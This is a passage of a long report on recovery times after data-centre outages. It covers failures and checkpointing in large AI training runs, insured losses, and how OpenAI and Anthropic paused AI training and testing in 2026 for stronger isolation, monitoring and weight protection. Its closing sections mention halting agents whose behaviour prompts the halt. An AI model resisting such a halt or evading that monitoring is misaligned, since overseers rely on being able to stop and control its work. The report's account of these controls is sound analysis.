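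The improvement is probably real but smaller than the difference between those two numbers. According to Prince's original account, every service was restored by 04:25 on 4 November 2023, less than 41 hours after the power failed and about 30 hours after it was stable again. The 72 hours may include rebuilding servers that customers did not need, and Cloudflare doesn't say when it started or stopped counting in either case. The second power failure was also simpler to fix. In 2023 the data centre's owner had to find replacements for faulty circuit breakers, while in 2024 it only had to correct the breakers' settings.

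Meta has switched off several of its regions in drills, so it must know how long they take to restart, but its account of the drills doesn't include the times. Amazon's customers might learn more after a real failure, because AWS promises to publish a summary when a total power failure has a broad and significant impact on customers. It keeps each summary available for at least five years.

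## Large AI training runs, progress lost and time to resume

Once the systems beneath it are working again, a training run has to reload its last saved state and repeat any training done since. Engineers know a good deal about this part of a recovery because a run on tens of thousands of chips typically breaks down several times a day, even when the power stays on.

### Why one failed GPU stops a run

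Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. In each step, the GPUs process a batch of data, calculate how every weight should change, combine their results and update the weights. Developers usually divide the GPUs into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model and process different data. Within a group, each GPU holds only part of the model, such as a few of its layers.

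Most large runs are synchronous: no GPU starts the next step until all of them have finished the current one, so one failed GPU soon leaves the whole cluster waiting. The others can't continue without it because its group needs the part of the model it held, and the software that connects the GPUs normally fixes the list of participants when the job starts (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

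A cluster fails far more often than any one of its parts. If failures are independent, the cluster's mean time between failures (MTBF) is the MTBF of one device divided by the number of devices. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an MTBF of about 80,000 hours, or nine years, for a single GPU, so a cluster of 16,000 would lose one every five hours on average. Real clusters fail more often because servers, cables and software fail too. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *MoFa* (AIH Training Team, 2025) attributes more than half of them to GPU-related faults.

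In later figures from Meta, Salpekar and colleagues counted 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers in a run on about 32,000 GPUs. With eight GPUs to a server, that is one interruption every 2.6 hours. The same rate would interrupt a run on 100,000 GPUs about every 50 minutes, but they put that interval at 18 minutes and don't explain why it is so much shorter.

### What a checkpoint holds

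A checkpoint has to contain everything the run needs to continue as if it had never stopped. Besides the weights, it stores the running averages of earlier changes kept by the optimizer, the software that decides how far to move each weight. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, put the memory that Adam, a common optimizer, needs at six times that of the weights. The checkpoint also records the state of the random-number generators and the run's position in the training data, so that the run neither skips nor repeats any data.

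Zhao and colleagues note that a complete checkpoint for a model with 70 billion weights exceeds 500 gigabytes. To save one, the GPUs copy their state to the server's ordinary memory, and the server then sends it to storage, often while the next training step is running. In one of Zhao and colleagues' measurements, this background copying made each step take about seven times as long because it competed with training for the link between the GPU and the server's memory. Developers therefore save checkpoints at intervals, and after a failure the run restarts from the last one it finished writing.

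### From the failure to the next new step

The operator has to notice the failure and find the machine responsible. A program that crashes usually leaves an error message. Wan and colleagues found that such failures at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace. Failures that leave no error message take longer. NCCL, the NVIDIA software that carries data between GPUs, waits ten minutes by default for a GPU that isn't responding before it times out, according to Zhao and colleagues. ByteDance's engineers needed more than an hour and a half to trace one hang, and more than eight hours of tests to find GPUs that occasionally calculated wrong answers.

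Once the faulty machine is found, the operator needs a replacement. Meta's simplest method was to return all the job's GPUs to the company's scheduling software and request a new set, which took up to five minutes. Keeping a few spare servers on standby avoids most of that wait.

The GPUs must then reconnect to one another, which takes longer in larger clusters. In Meta's tests, it took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Each GPU then loads its part of the checkpoint, and the time for this and other loading work hardly changed with cluster size. The first training step can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for an ordinary step, because the software has to compile code and refill its buffers of training data.

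Altogether, a restart took up to ten minutes on about 100,000 GPUs. With a failure every 18 minutes, a ten-minute restart would leave eight minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. The individual timings are rough because Salpekar and colleagues could not repeat tests of that size.

The 44% also leaves out the time spent repeating the training done between the last checkpoint and the failure. Meta writes a checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes. In *PHOENIX*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculate that going back to such a checkpoint would mean repeating nearly 17 minutes of work on average, which is longer than the restart itself. With 18 minutes between failures, a run that always went back to a stored checkpoint would spend most of its time restarting and repeating work.

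### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints cost time in saving, and infrequent ones cost time in repeated work. If T is the interval between checkpoints, δ the time taken to save one and M the cluster's MTBF, then

share of time lost = δ / T + T / (2M)

The term δ / T is the time spent saving. A failure comes, on average, halfway through an interval and so wastes T / 2 of training, and since one failure occurs every M hours, repeated work takes up T / (2M) of the time. A longer interval reduces the saving and increases the repetition. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives the Young/Daly interval, named after the researchers who derived it:

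T = √(2 × δ × M)

Because of the square root, a cluster that fails a quarter as often should save half as often. Restart time doesn't appear in the formula because restarting takes the same time whatever the interval. The formula assumes that saving is quick compared with the time between failures and that failures happen at random, though Xie and colleagues point out that real failures can come in bursts. Site-wide power cuts are so rare that they barely change M, so they have almost no effect on the interval the formula gives.

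### A 504-GPU cluster

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) gives a detailed record of how failures affected a real training run on a much smaller cluster. Several companies used the cluster, which had 63 servers and 504 GPUs in South Korea, to train a model with 102 billion weights in late 2025. The training job used 60 servers and left three as spares. Lablup makes the software that managed the cluster, so it has an interest in showing that its automatic restarts work.

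The run ended abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours of training, a mean time between failures (MTBF) of 56.2 hours. Each stop lost an average of 0.98 hours of progress, for a total of 22.6 hours, or 1.7% of the training time. When operators ended a run themselves shortly after a checkpoint, they lost only three to six minutes, while unexpected failures later in the checkpoint interval lost two to three hours. The 23 stops seem to include some made by operators, so unplanned failures probably happened less often than once every 56 hours.

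Lablup estimated that saving a checkpoint on this cluster took about 18 to 32 seconds, so an operator allowed to finish one more save before a halt would lose almost no progress.

For most of the run, the operators saved a checkpoint every 2 hours and 13 minutes, about three times the 45 minutes that the Young/Daly formula recommends. The longer interval wasted little time, as saving and repeated work took an estimated 2.2% of the total, compared with 1.3% at the recommended interval.

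More time was lost to idling than to repeated work. Loading the checkpoint and training data took 33 minutes on average, which was only part of the delay. The cluster was typically down for 3.3 hours when people restarted the job by hand and 1.9 hours when software did, though the 1.9-hour figure is based on only four cases. One manual restart took 53 hours. The longest delays followed failures at night or at weekends.

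Many attempts to start the job also failed, with only 13 of 104 manual starts getting as far as training. Lablup reports a 33% success rate for automatic retries, but it counts each series of retries as one success or failure. Of the 61 individual retries, 4 worked, a lower rate than for manual starts. In one series, the software tried 30 times without success because the underlying fault was still there. In another case, retries failed for hours because replacement hardware had no valid software licence, which left fewer than the 60 servers the job needed.

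Some problems appeared only at full size. Early on, loading the training data took more than eight hours, although tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. Sixty servers requesting many small pieces of data at once had overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. After the companies reorganised the data and adjusted the storage, the same step took less than eight minutes. An operator who has only restarted part of a cluster could meet a similar problem when restarting all of it.

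### Restarts measured in seconds

Several groups have built systems that shorten these restarts. Most keep a recent copy of each GPU's state in another server's memory, so that a replacement server can fetch it without loading it from storage. They also keep replacement servers ready or prepare the software in advance.

ByteDance's ByteRobust system keeps spare servers with their software already loaded. It also saves a checkpoint at every step, which slows training by less than 0.9%. The company reports that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time training. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, restarting after a change to the training code took 65 seconds instead of 768, because the software could stay in place on healthy machines.

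FFTrainer, built at Tsinghua University, cut recovery on 128 consumer-grade GPUs to 29 seconds, from 994 with the older system that Zhao and colleagues used for comparison. Most of the gain came from faster software setup, not from checkpoints. The older system took 813 seconds to create a software environment and install programs on the replacement machine, whereas FFTrainer prepares these before the run begins and needs 7 seconds. It also reduces the time to detect a failure from 15 seconds to 6, and the time to reconnect and load the training state from 166 seconds to 16.

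PHOENIX replaces a failed server without ending the job. Xie and colleagues tested it on up to 512 GPUs, and it resumed training in under 40 seconds, compared with an average of 150 seconds for a restart from a checkpoint. Recovery time rose from 17 seconds with 32 GPUs to 30 seconds with 512, mainly because a larger cluster takes longer to reconnect. The recovery time with 100,000 GPUs is unknown.

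Meta's approach lets most of the cluster keep training when part of it stops. Salpekar and colleagues divided about 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model. When they shut one group down, the other 11 paused, then continued without it. They paused again when the missing group copied their current state and rejoined. The two pauses totalled about three minutes, compared with ten for a full restart. Salpekar and colleagues estimate this would raise productive time from 44% to 80%.

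| System | GPUs in the test | Restart without it | Restart with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteRobust, after a code change | 16,384 | 768 s | 65 s |
| FFTrainer | 128 | 994 s | 29 s |
| PHOENIX | Up to 512 | 150 s | Under 40 s |
| Meta's 12 groups | About 98,000 | About 600 s | About 180 s of pauses |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because the researchers started and stopped timing at different points. They also chose and caused the failures, usually in an otherwise healthy cluster.

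In Meta's test, software that prevents abrupt changes in the cluster's power use also added 45 seconds to the delay when all the GPUs paused. Meta says it has since found a way to avoid this. A halt that idles every GPU at once could trigger the same safeguard, but the extra delay would hardly matter if the stop lasted hours.

### What a stop costs on 100,000 GPUs

If a run uses 100,000 GPUs, its cluster fails once an hour and saving a checkpoint takes 60 seconds, the Young/Daly interval between checkpoints is √(2 × 60 × 3,600), or 657 seconds (about 11 minutes). A stop at a random moment loses half an interval of work on average, about five and a half minutes. Across all the GPUs, that comes to about 9,100 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour). If the cluster then stands idle for eight hours, the owner loses another 800,000 GPU-hours, nearly 90 times as much.

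At the earlier example's illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the repeated work would cost about $18,000 and the idle time $1.6 million. Actual costs depend on the chip and on whether the developer owns or rents it, but the ratio between the two amounts is the same at any hourly price.

An MTBF of one hour is fairly generous for a cluster of this size, given Meta's estimate of 18 minutes. A longer MTBF would increase the progress lost in a single stop, because the operator would save less often. The table compares several MTBFs for the same 100,000 GPUs.

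| Assumption | Interval | Average progress lost | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure every 18 minutes | 6 min | 5,000 GPU-hours | $10,000 |
| One failure an hour | 11 min | 9,100 GPU-hours | $18,000 |
| Meta's checkpoints to storage | 33 min | 28,000 GPU-hours | $56,000 |
| The 504-GPU cluster's usual interval | 2 h 13 min | 111,000 GPU-hours | $220,000 |
| One checkpoint every five hours | 5 h | 250,000 GPU-hours | $500,000 |

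Even with five hours between checkpoints, an abrupt stop loses an average of two and a half hours of progress, less than a third of the time lost in eight idle hours. On average, a run loses more time to repeated work than to sitting idle only if the stop is shorter than half the checkpoint interval, which is five and a half minutes for the run that saves every 11 minutes.

Routine failures already take up much of such a run's time. In the one-hour example, saving takes about 9% of the running time and repeated work another 9%. If every failure also needs a ten-minute restart, the run loses about 30% of each day, or seven hours. An eight-hour stop would lose roughly as much time as the run already loses on an ordinary day. Developers who save in the background or use a system like those above lose less each day, so the same stop would be larger relative to their normal losses.

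### When the whole site loses power

The fast recovery systems depend on most of the cluster surviving. A power cut to the whole site erases every server's working memory at once, including all the copies servers keep for one another.

Xie and colleagues warn that the failure of a network switch or a power unit shared by several servers can destroy both a GPU's state and its copy. They propose putting the copies in different racks or keeping two copies instead of one. That protects against the loss of a rack, but not against all the racks losing power together. Zhao and colleagues calculate that FFTrainer could recover from memory more than 99% of the time over 12 hours, even with 10,000 or more servers, but they assume that servers fail independently.

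After a site-wide power cut, the run has to return to a checkpoint on disk. Fast recovery from memory can make that checkpoint older, because it removes most of the reason to write to storage often. FFTrainer's designers suggest a conventional full checkpoint every 500 steps or so as a fallback. At their reported 36 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion weights, 500 steps take five hours, so a power cut would lose two and a half hours of progress on average. In PHOENIX's simulated run, full checkpoints came every 5,000 steps, or about every 2.9 hours. Meta's 33-minute interval gives better protection, and Salpekar and colleagues say that these checkpoints exist for restarts of the full system.

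The newest checkpoint may also be unusable if the power failed while the run was writing it, and the run must then go back one more interval. In the 11-minute example, that would triple the average loss to about 27,000 GPU-hours, which is still small compared with the GPU-hours lost to idle time. Losing access to all the checkpoints for several hours would matter more. This could happen if the storage that holds them needs repair, as storage did in Google's London zone. ByteRobust also keeps copies on the servers' own drives, which could be used after a power cut if the drives had finished writing them and the servers start again.

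Spare servers lose power along with the rest and must also be restarted, and there may be too few of them. Wan and colleagues chose four spares for a cluster of 1,024 servers because servers normally fail one at a time. If 1% of the servers failed to restart after a power cut (the real rate is unknown), about ten would need replacing. Many jobs can't start until every server they need is available. An operator without enough servers can reconfigure the run to use fewer, but must then redistribute the checkpoint across the remaining GPUs.

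Loading data would probably also take longer after a power cut. Lablup observed that a server restarting only the training program can sometimes reuse data left in its memory from the previous session. A power cut empties that memory, so every server has to read everything from storage at the same time. On the 504-GPU cluster, each server normally loaded about 200 gigabytes over about 25 minutes when a session began, and the storage system ran at only about a fifth of its maximum speed.

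None of these studies measures how long a large training run takes to resume after its whole site loses power. Salpekar and colleagues list the causes of 678 interruptions to the 32,000-GPU run, which include two cooling faults but no loss of power to a site. The ten-minute restart on 100,000 GPUs is best read as the time needed once the servers are ready and everything else the job depends on is working.

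Spreading a run over several buildings offers some protection, unless a shutdown order covers all of them. Meta's 12 groups occupied four buildings, or three in each if evenly divided. If one building lost power, the other nine groups could in principle continue, provided the network and storage they relied on were elsewhere. Salpekar and colleagues shut down only one group in their full-scale test, but in smaller tests on 256 GPUs they removed three groups at once and found no lasting harm to the model.

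### Reinforcement learning runs

The figures above come from pretraining, in which a model learns from a fixed dataset. Developers then often train the model further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training software adjusts its weights based on how well it did. The model may act as an agent, for example by writing and testing a program over several hours inside an isolated computer environment.

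A reinforcement learning run that trains an agent holds state that an ordinary checkpoint of the weights and optimizer doesn't save. Each unfinished attempt has a record of what the agent has done so far and an environment with files, running programs and perhaps a database. There may also be a queue of finished attempts that the training software has not yet used. If only the weights and optimizer are restored, learning resumes from the checkpoint but the unfinished attempts have to start again.

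An abrupt stop can lose more work than the checkpoint interval suggests when a training run uses agents that work on long tasks. If 10,000 agents were each working on a four-hour task, they would be halfway through on average at a random moment. A stop would therefore discard 20,000 agent-hours of work, even if the weights had been saved only minutes earlier. The equivalent in GPU-hours depends on how many agents share a GPU and how much of their time they spend waiting for programs to run.

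Developers can save the environments too, but this is harder than saving weights. A copy of an environment must include its files and the memory of its running programs, and it must match the agent's record from the same moment. Recording every action and replaying them all later takes less space, but the replay can turn out differently if a program depends on the time or on a live website. Restoring a copy can't undo anything the agent did outside the environment, such as sending a message.

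Discarding unfinished attempts could also bias the training for a while. Short tasks finish first after a restart, so the earliest updates would come mostly from them. The developer can wait for some longer tasks to finish before updating the weights, but this leaves the GPUs that do the updating idle for longer.

Routine failures, however, may do less damage than in pretraining. Agents usually work independently, so losing one server need not stop the others, although one failure can still stop all the GPUs that update the weights. An operator who has time can stop assigning new tasks and let the agents finish their current ones, which loses very little work but could take hours if some tasks are long. A fast halt means freezing or abandoning unfinished attempts. The operator cannot let the agents finish if their behaviour is the reason for the halt.

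## Restoration times and losses compared

In the outages described so far, the last customers waited from under two hours to three months for service to return. Three more events from 2026 add to the comparison. Two are failures at Microsoft, which published a time for nearly every stage of the restart. The third is the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf, which destroyed equipment.

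### Two restarts at Microsoft

On 7 February 2026 a transformer failed at a data centre in Microsoft's West US region. The generators started, but a faulty control system did not transfer the load to them, and the UPS batteries ran out at 07:58 UTC, four minutes after the failure. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), staff had 90% of the racks running on generators by 09:31 and all of them by 11:29. They added the remaining racks slowly because the control system was in an inconsistent state and they did not want to disrupt the power they had already restored.

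Six groups of storage servers had lost power, and four recovered normally. In the other two, many servers could not finish starting because files they had to download arrived late or not at all. Microsoft had no automatic remedy, so engineers recovered these servers by hand and finished at 19:05. Meanwhile, so many servers needed checks and repairs at once that the region's shared recovery systems slowed down, until engineers set them to postpone less important work. The last servers returned at 23:30 and the last service at 04:24 the next day, 20 hours and 26 minutes after the batteries ran out. About 83% of that time came after every rack had power. Amazon had a similar bottleneck when starting servers in Virginia 14 years earlier.

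On 29 May lightning cut the utility supply to several data centres in another Microsoft region, West US 2. This time the generators took over in all three availability zones. An automatic lockout then kept part of the cooling plant off to protect its machinery, and from 04:40 UTC overheating servers began to shut down. Staff had the cooling working again by 06:00, and half of the affected virtual machines were running 15 minutes later.

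Storage again took longest. According to Microsoft, engineers had to check the data on the affected systems by hand and in sequence, and could do little to speed this up. About 95% of virtual machines were back by noon, but the last two services, which process monitoring records and had a backlog to clear, returned at 02:30 the next morning. Customers had 22 hours of disruption even though the generators had worked. The cooling fault also affected at least one data centre in every zone, so a customer with copies in two zones could have lost both.

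### How far Amazon has restored its Gulf sites

In early March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close to one in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power and water damage from firefighting, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The strikes disabled two of the UAE region's three zones at once, so recovery plans that relied on a second zone failed, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. A second Bahrain zone failed in April, and the whole region went offline.

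At the end of April, Amazon had stopped billing customers in the UAE and expected recovery there to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It is still working on the other two UAE zones and the systems they share, but has given no date for restoring the region. For Bahrain, it has promised only a further update in early 2027. An outage tracker run by the software company Control Plane still listed both regions as open incidents on 10 November, more than eight months after the strikes, according to Financial Express.

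Most customers are working again from other locations. Amazon began advising its Bahrain customers to move after the first zone was damaged in March, and most had done so before the second failed, according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. The weeks between the two failures gave them time to copy their data out. If both zones had failed on the same day, customers would have needed backups already stored in another region.

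### The outages side by side

The table lists recoveries roughly from shortest to longest. Times start when customers lost service or when the power failed, depending on which the operator published. For sites that overheated, the third column gives the time without cooling.

| Outage | Cause | Time without power | Most service back | Last customer back | Lasting damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
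| Amazon, Ohio, July 2022 | Power | 22 min | 26 min | 1 h 40 min | Some hardware |
| Google, Oregon, August 2026 | Network | None | 2 h 22 min | Over 4 h 20 min | None reported |
| Facebook, October 2021 | Network | None | Over 6 h | Not published | None reported |
| Amazon, Virginia, June 2012 | Power | 20 min | 3 to 4 h | 6 h 41 min (90% of suspect disks) | None reported |
| Nebius, March 2026 | Power, repeatedly | Not published | 1 h 46 min | 9 h 32 min | None reported |
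| Amazon, Sydney, June 2016 | Power | 1 h 21 min | 2 h 35 min | 9 h 35 min | Hard drives; under 0.01% of disk volumes |
| Cloudflare, Oregon, March 2024 | Power | Not published | 7 min (main control services) | About 10 h | None reported |
| Amazon, Virginia, December 2021 | Power | 44 min to 1 h 28 min | Not published | 10 h 19 min | Some hardware |
| Google, London, October 2026 | Power | 1 h 20 min | 6 h 8 min | 12 h | None reported |
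| Google, Netherlands, July 2026 | Cooling | Cooling out 4 h 41 min | 9 h 24 min (VMware Engine) | 16 h 3 min | None reported |
| Microsoft, West US, February 2026 | Power | 1 h 33 min (90% of racks) to 3 h 31 min | 15 h 32 min | 20 h 26 min | None reported |
| Microsoft, West US 2, May 2026 | Cooling | Cooling out 1 h 36 min | 7 h 36 min | 22 h 6 min | None reported |
| Amazon, Virginia, May 2026 | Cooling | About 5 h (first servers) | 21 h 30 min | After about 28 h | Not published |
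| Amazon, Virginia, October 2025 | Software | None | 14 h 2 min | 28 h 17 min | None reported |
| Cloudflare, Oregon, November 2023 | Power | About 11 h | Not published | About 41 h | None reported |
| Amazon, Dublin, August 2011 | Power | 1 h 13 min | 3 h 8 min ("many") | 3 days 10 h (98% of suspect disks) | None reported |
| Microsoft, Sydney, August 2023 | Cooling | Cooling out 3 h 31 min | 12 h 10 min | 4 days 10 h | Storage parts |
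| South Korean government, Daejeon, September 2025 | Fire | 41 h (first systems restarted) | 48 days | 94 days | One hall; some records |
| Amazon, UAE, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Not published | Not by 10 November | Not by 10 November | Buildings; data held only in one zone |
| Amazon, Bahrain, March 2026 | Drone strikes | Not published | Not by 10 November | Not by 10 November | Buildings; data held only in the region |

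### Time without power

Eight of these outages began with a sudden power cut and have published times for both the cut and the recovery: the Amazon failures of 2011 to 2022, Cloudflare's in 2023, Google's in London and Microsoft's in West US. The power was off for between 20 minutes and about 11 hours. The time from the loss of power to the last published recovery milestone was between about 3.7 and 67 times as long as the cut itself, and in every case more than 70% of that time came after the power returned.

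The length of a power cut is a poor predictor of how long recovery takes. Dublin, Sydney and London lost power for 73, 81 and 80 minutes, but their last published recoveries came after 82 hours, under ten hours and 12 hours respectively. This is probably because most of the harm happens when the power goes, so each extra hour without power adds roughly an hour to the outage but little to the repair work. Backlogs are the main exception, because queued jobs and expired records pile up for as long as a system is down.

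These ratios probably overstate what usually happens, because operators write detailed reports on their worst failures and rarely on a site that loses power and recovers in ten minutes.

### From hours to days and months

Outages that ended within a day mostly left equipment and data intact, or did so little damage that software could repair nearly all of it. Engineers had to recover a minority of machines by hand, but they could restart most of the site meanwhile.

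Recovery took days when much of the work was slow, such as copying suspect disks at Amazon in Dublin, testing parts one at a time at Microsoft in Sydney, or rebuilding thousands of servers at Cloudflare. This work grows with the number of suspect machines or disks, so a larger site takes longer unless its operator can add people.

Recovery from physical destruction takes months because new equipment has to be ordered, delivered and installed, and in the Gulf Amazon has had to do this during a conflict. The UAE is now considering dispersed or underground sites for a major AI data centre, according to the Reuters report. In Daejeon, hundreds of undamaged systems also stayed off for weeks, partly because the operator had no reliable list of them and no target times for restoring them.

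### One outage, several lengths

Microsoft's figure of 22 hours and 6 minutes for West US 2 is the longest of several published. Pingoru's *Azure incident* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's live updates, records 14 hours and 54 minutes. Snowflake's *Azure* (2026), a status notice from a data-analysis company that runs on Microsoft's cloud, lists a disruption from 05:15 to 07:24, a little over two hours. Snowflake's customers may have had a short outage on the same day that another company lost its monitoring for 22 hours.

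A customer can also take longer to recover than its provider, a delay that providers' figures leave out. After Microsoft's email failure in November 2026, the city council in Hamilton, New Zealand, kept online payments closed over the weekend while staff checked its services one by one. Payments reopened on Monday afternoon, according to Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?*

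Nearly every time in the table comes from the operator that had the outage, which also chose the start and end points. Operators have reasons to prefer short times, since refunds and reputation depend on them. Outsiders such as Snowflake can check when a service became unreachable, but they can't see how long storage repairs took or how many servers died. "None reported" in the last column means only that the operator mentioned no damage. Microsoft's account of West US 2 is a preliminary review and may change.

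### How insurers estimate an outage

Modelling firms publish loss estimates within days of a large outage, before most claims arrive. They estimate which companies depend on the failed service, how much each would lose while it was down, and how much of that loss insurance would cover.

Ali's *Understanding insured losses from the October AWS cloud outage* describes how the risk-modelling firm Moody's estimated insured losses from Amazon's October 2025 failure in Virginia. Moody's identified more than 570 service providers affected by the fault, then ran a set of modelled outages against a database of about 1.84 million American cyber insurance policies. The average estimate was $22 million, with a 95% chance that the total would not exceed $76 million. That average is about $12 per policy in the database, though most policyholders presumably lost nothing they could claim for.

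Business and professional services had the most affected companies, but retail had the largest insured losses. An accountant whose files are unavailable for a morning can usually do the work in the afternoon, while a shop may lose the sale.

Policy terms then remove much of what remains. Most business-interruption cover has a waiting period, during which the customer bears its own loss. If r is the loss per hour, D the length of the outage for that customer and w the waiting period, a simple policy pays

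payout = r × (D − w)

up to the policy's limit, and nothing if D is shorter than w. (Some policies pay from the first hour once the wait is over.) Marsh Re, a reinsurance broker, puts typical waits at four hours for small companies and 12 hours or more for large ones, according to Infobae's *Las aseguradoras calculan pérdidas de hasta USD 500 millones* (2026). A large company that lost $50,000 an hour in Google's London outage, and recovered when most machines did, would have lost about $300,000 and received nothing from a policy with a 12-hour wait.

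### The Microsoft 365 estimates

On 12 November 2026 Exchange Online, the service behind Microsoft's business email, began refusing connections. Teams, Copilot and other Microsoft 365 products also failed or slowed in 74 countries. No data centre had lost power. *You Haven't Got Mail* (2026), a guide for policyholders by the law firm Bracewell, summarises Microsoft's preliminary explanation. A software defect had gone unnoticed since July in the gateway that carries traffic to these services. About 15 hours before the failure, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateway, which was also short of almost 14% of its servers for an unrelated reason. Under the extra load some servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to the others, and the failure spread until more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

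FOX 13 Seattle's *Microsoft apologizes for nationwide outage, but what took so long?* reports that Microsoft let traffic back in phases, which the company said took longer but kept the recovery stable. Reports differ on how long the recovery took. Eurasia Review gives about 24 hours, citing Microsoft's timeline, and Infobae about 30. Bracewell gives roughly 36, counting from almost eight hours later than Infobae does. Báo Mới's *Sự cố Microsoft 365* gives 38 hours in all, including 18 hours of severe disruption.

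Estimates of insured losses vary even more. The credit-rating firm Morningstar DBRS put them at $300 million to $500 million. CyberCube, a firm that models cyber risk, expected less than $100 million and gave $350 million as a cautious upper limit. Kovrr, another risk-modelling company, gave a preliminary estimate of up to $700 million. For comparison, CyberCube estimated $400 million to $1.5 billion for the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, when a faulty security update crashed computers around the world.

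Much of the disagreement is about how many policies will pay at all. Insurers designed cyber cover mainly for attacks, and Microsoft's failure was an accident at an outside supplier. CyberCube says that most policies pay only if their business-interruption clause extends to such accidents, and that many companies quickly switched to other ways of communicating. Tom Dryden of the insurance broker McGill and Partners told Business Insurance that competition has made this cover common, but warned that a wide outage isn't necessarily a costly one. Claimants have to prove lost profit or extra expense, and much of the missing income may only have been delayed. CyberCube's reasons make the lower estimates more persuasive, but it will be months before the claims show whether those estimates are right.

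All of these figures are for insured losses. They mostly leave out the wages employers paid to staff who could not work, and the losses of companies without a policy that covered them.

### Who bears the cost

Companies' own survey estimates of their outage losses are hard to reconcile. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, cites an Uptime Institute finding that 57% of operators put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000, and a New Relic average of $1.85 million an hour. At New Relic's average, a single hour would cost more than about four in five of Uptime's respondents lost in a whole outage. New Relic sells monitoring software, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. But it also counts only high-impact outages, and a few very large companies can pull up an average, so both figures could be accurate for the companies they describe.

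The provider pays for replacement parts, staff and any income it gives up, such as the bills Amazon stopped sending in the UAE. If it misses the availability promised in its contract, it also owes service credits. A credit is usually a percentage of the customer's monthly bill, and customers generally have to ask for it. Suppose an online shop pays $20,000 a month for its machines and loses $10,000 of profit for each hour they are down. A six-hour outage costs the shop $60,000, and a 10% credit returns $2,000. Because the credit is based on the bill, a company that runs a large business on a few machines gets very little back.

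Customers bear most of the remaining losses, including the work of restoring their own systems and any data they had not copied elsewhere. Insurers cover part of these losses for some customers. The people those customers serve usually receive no compensation. Financial Express reports that British pharmacies warned of late prescriptions during the Microsoft 365 failure and that police forces could not receive crime reports online.

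AI training may have no outside customer, in which case the loss falls on whoever is paying for the chips, as in the earlier example of 100,000 idle GPUs. If the developer rents the chips, its contract determines whether it still owes rent during a shutdown that the provider did not cause.

### From one region to many

Moody's figure of $22 million for one failed region can't meaningfully be multiplied by the number of regions that a government ordered to stop, partly because insured losses don't grow in proportion to time. With a 12-hour waiting period, a company that loses $50,000 an hour receives nothing after six hours, $600,000 after a day and $3 million after three days. Payments stop growing at the policy's limit, and the company bears the rest of the loss. Insurers also often exclude losses that result from government orders, so a halt could cause very large losses and few valid claims.

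Past estimates also depend on the rest of the cloud working. Most of Amazon's Gulf customers recovered because they could move to other regions, but the failure of just one zone in London was enough to fill the two neighbouring zones. If many regions stopped together, customers would have nowhere to move, and each would lose more per hour than in any outage in the table.

Restarting many regions together could also create new failures. On 30 September 2026 a temporary freeze on updates to Azure's network gateways expired, and many updates resumed within a short time. The restarting gateways all requested their settings from control software that an earlier change had slowed down. Microsoft lists 33 affected regions and nearly six hours of disruption, although nobody had switched off a data centre. It now plans to resume paused updates in stages. Technicians and spare parts would also be scarce,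 because operators that share contractors and suppliers would all need them in the same week.

Insurers call this problem accumulation, when one event produces claims from many policyholders at once. In Business Today's *One cyberattack, thousands of claims*, the consultancy Deloitte India warns that insurers have too little claims history to price it well. They have even less evidence for pricing a shutdown of many regions, which has never happened.

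Multiplying could also give far too high a figure, because a halt might cover only AI training. The losses that Moody's modelled come from shops, manufacturers and software companies that need ordinary machines to answer customers. If those machines kept running, most of these companies would have no interruption to claim for.

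## How OpenAI and Anthropic halted AI work in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, stopped parts of their AI development while customers kept using their products. Most of this work was reinforcement learning or the testing of unreleased models. Neither company reported switching off any machines, so these were software halts. Their length depended on how quickly staff could make the work safe to resume, not on repairs to storage or hardware.

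| Halt | What stopped | How long | What had to change first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from July | Research runs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access | Resumed one workload at a time; many still paused on 18 August | Stronger isolation |
| OpenAI, from July | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Safer research environments, wider monitoring |
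| OpenAI, until 28 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Up to five and a half weeks | New safety and security requirements |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | 6 to 11 days | The gap closed, more attack tests |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking ability | Over by 31 August | New rules for outside testers |
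| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks; some still paused on 31 August | Automatic blocking, manual review |
| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Better protection of the weights, better-behaved models |

### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

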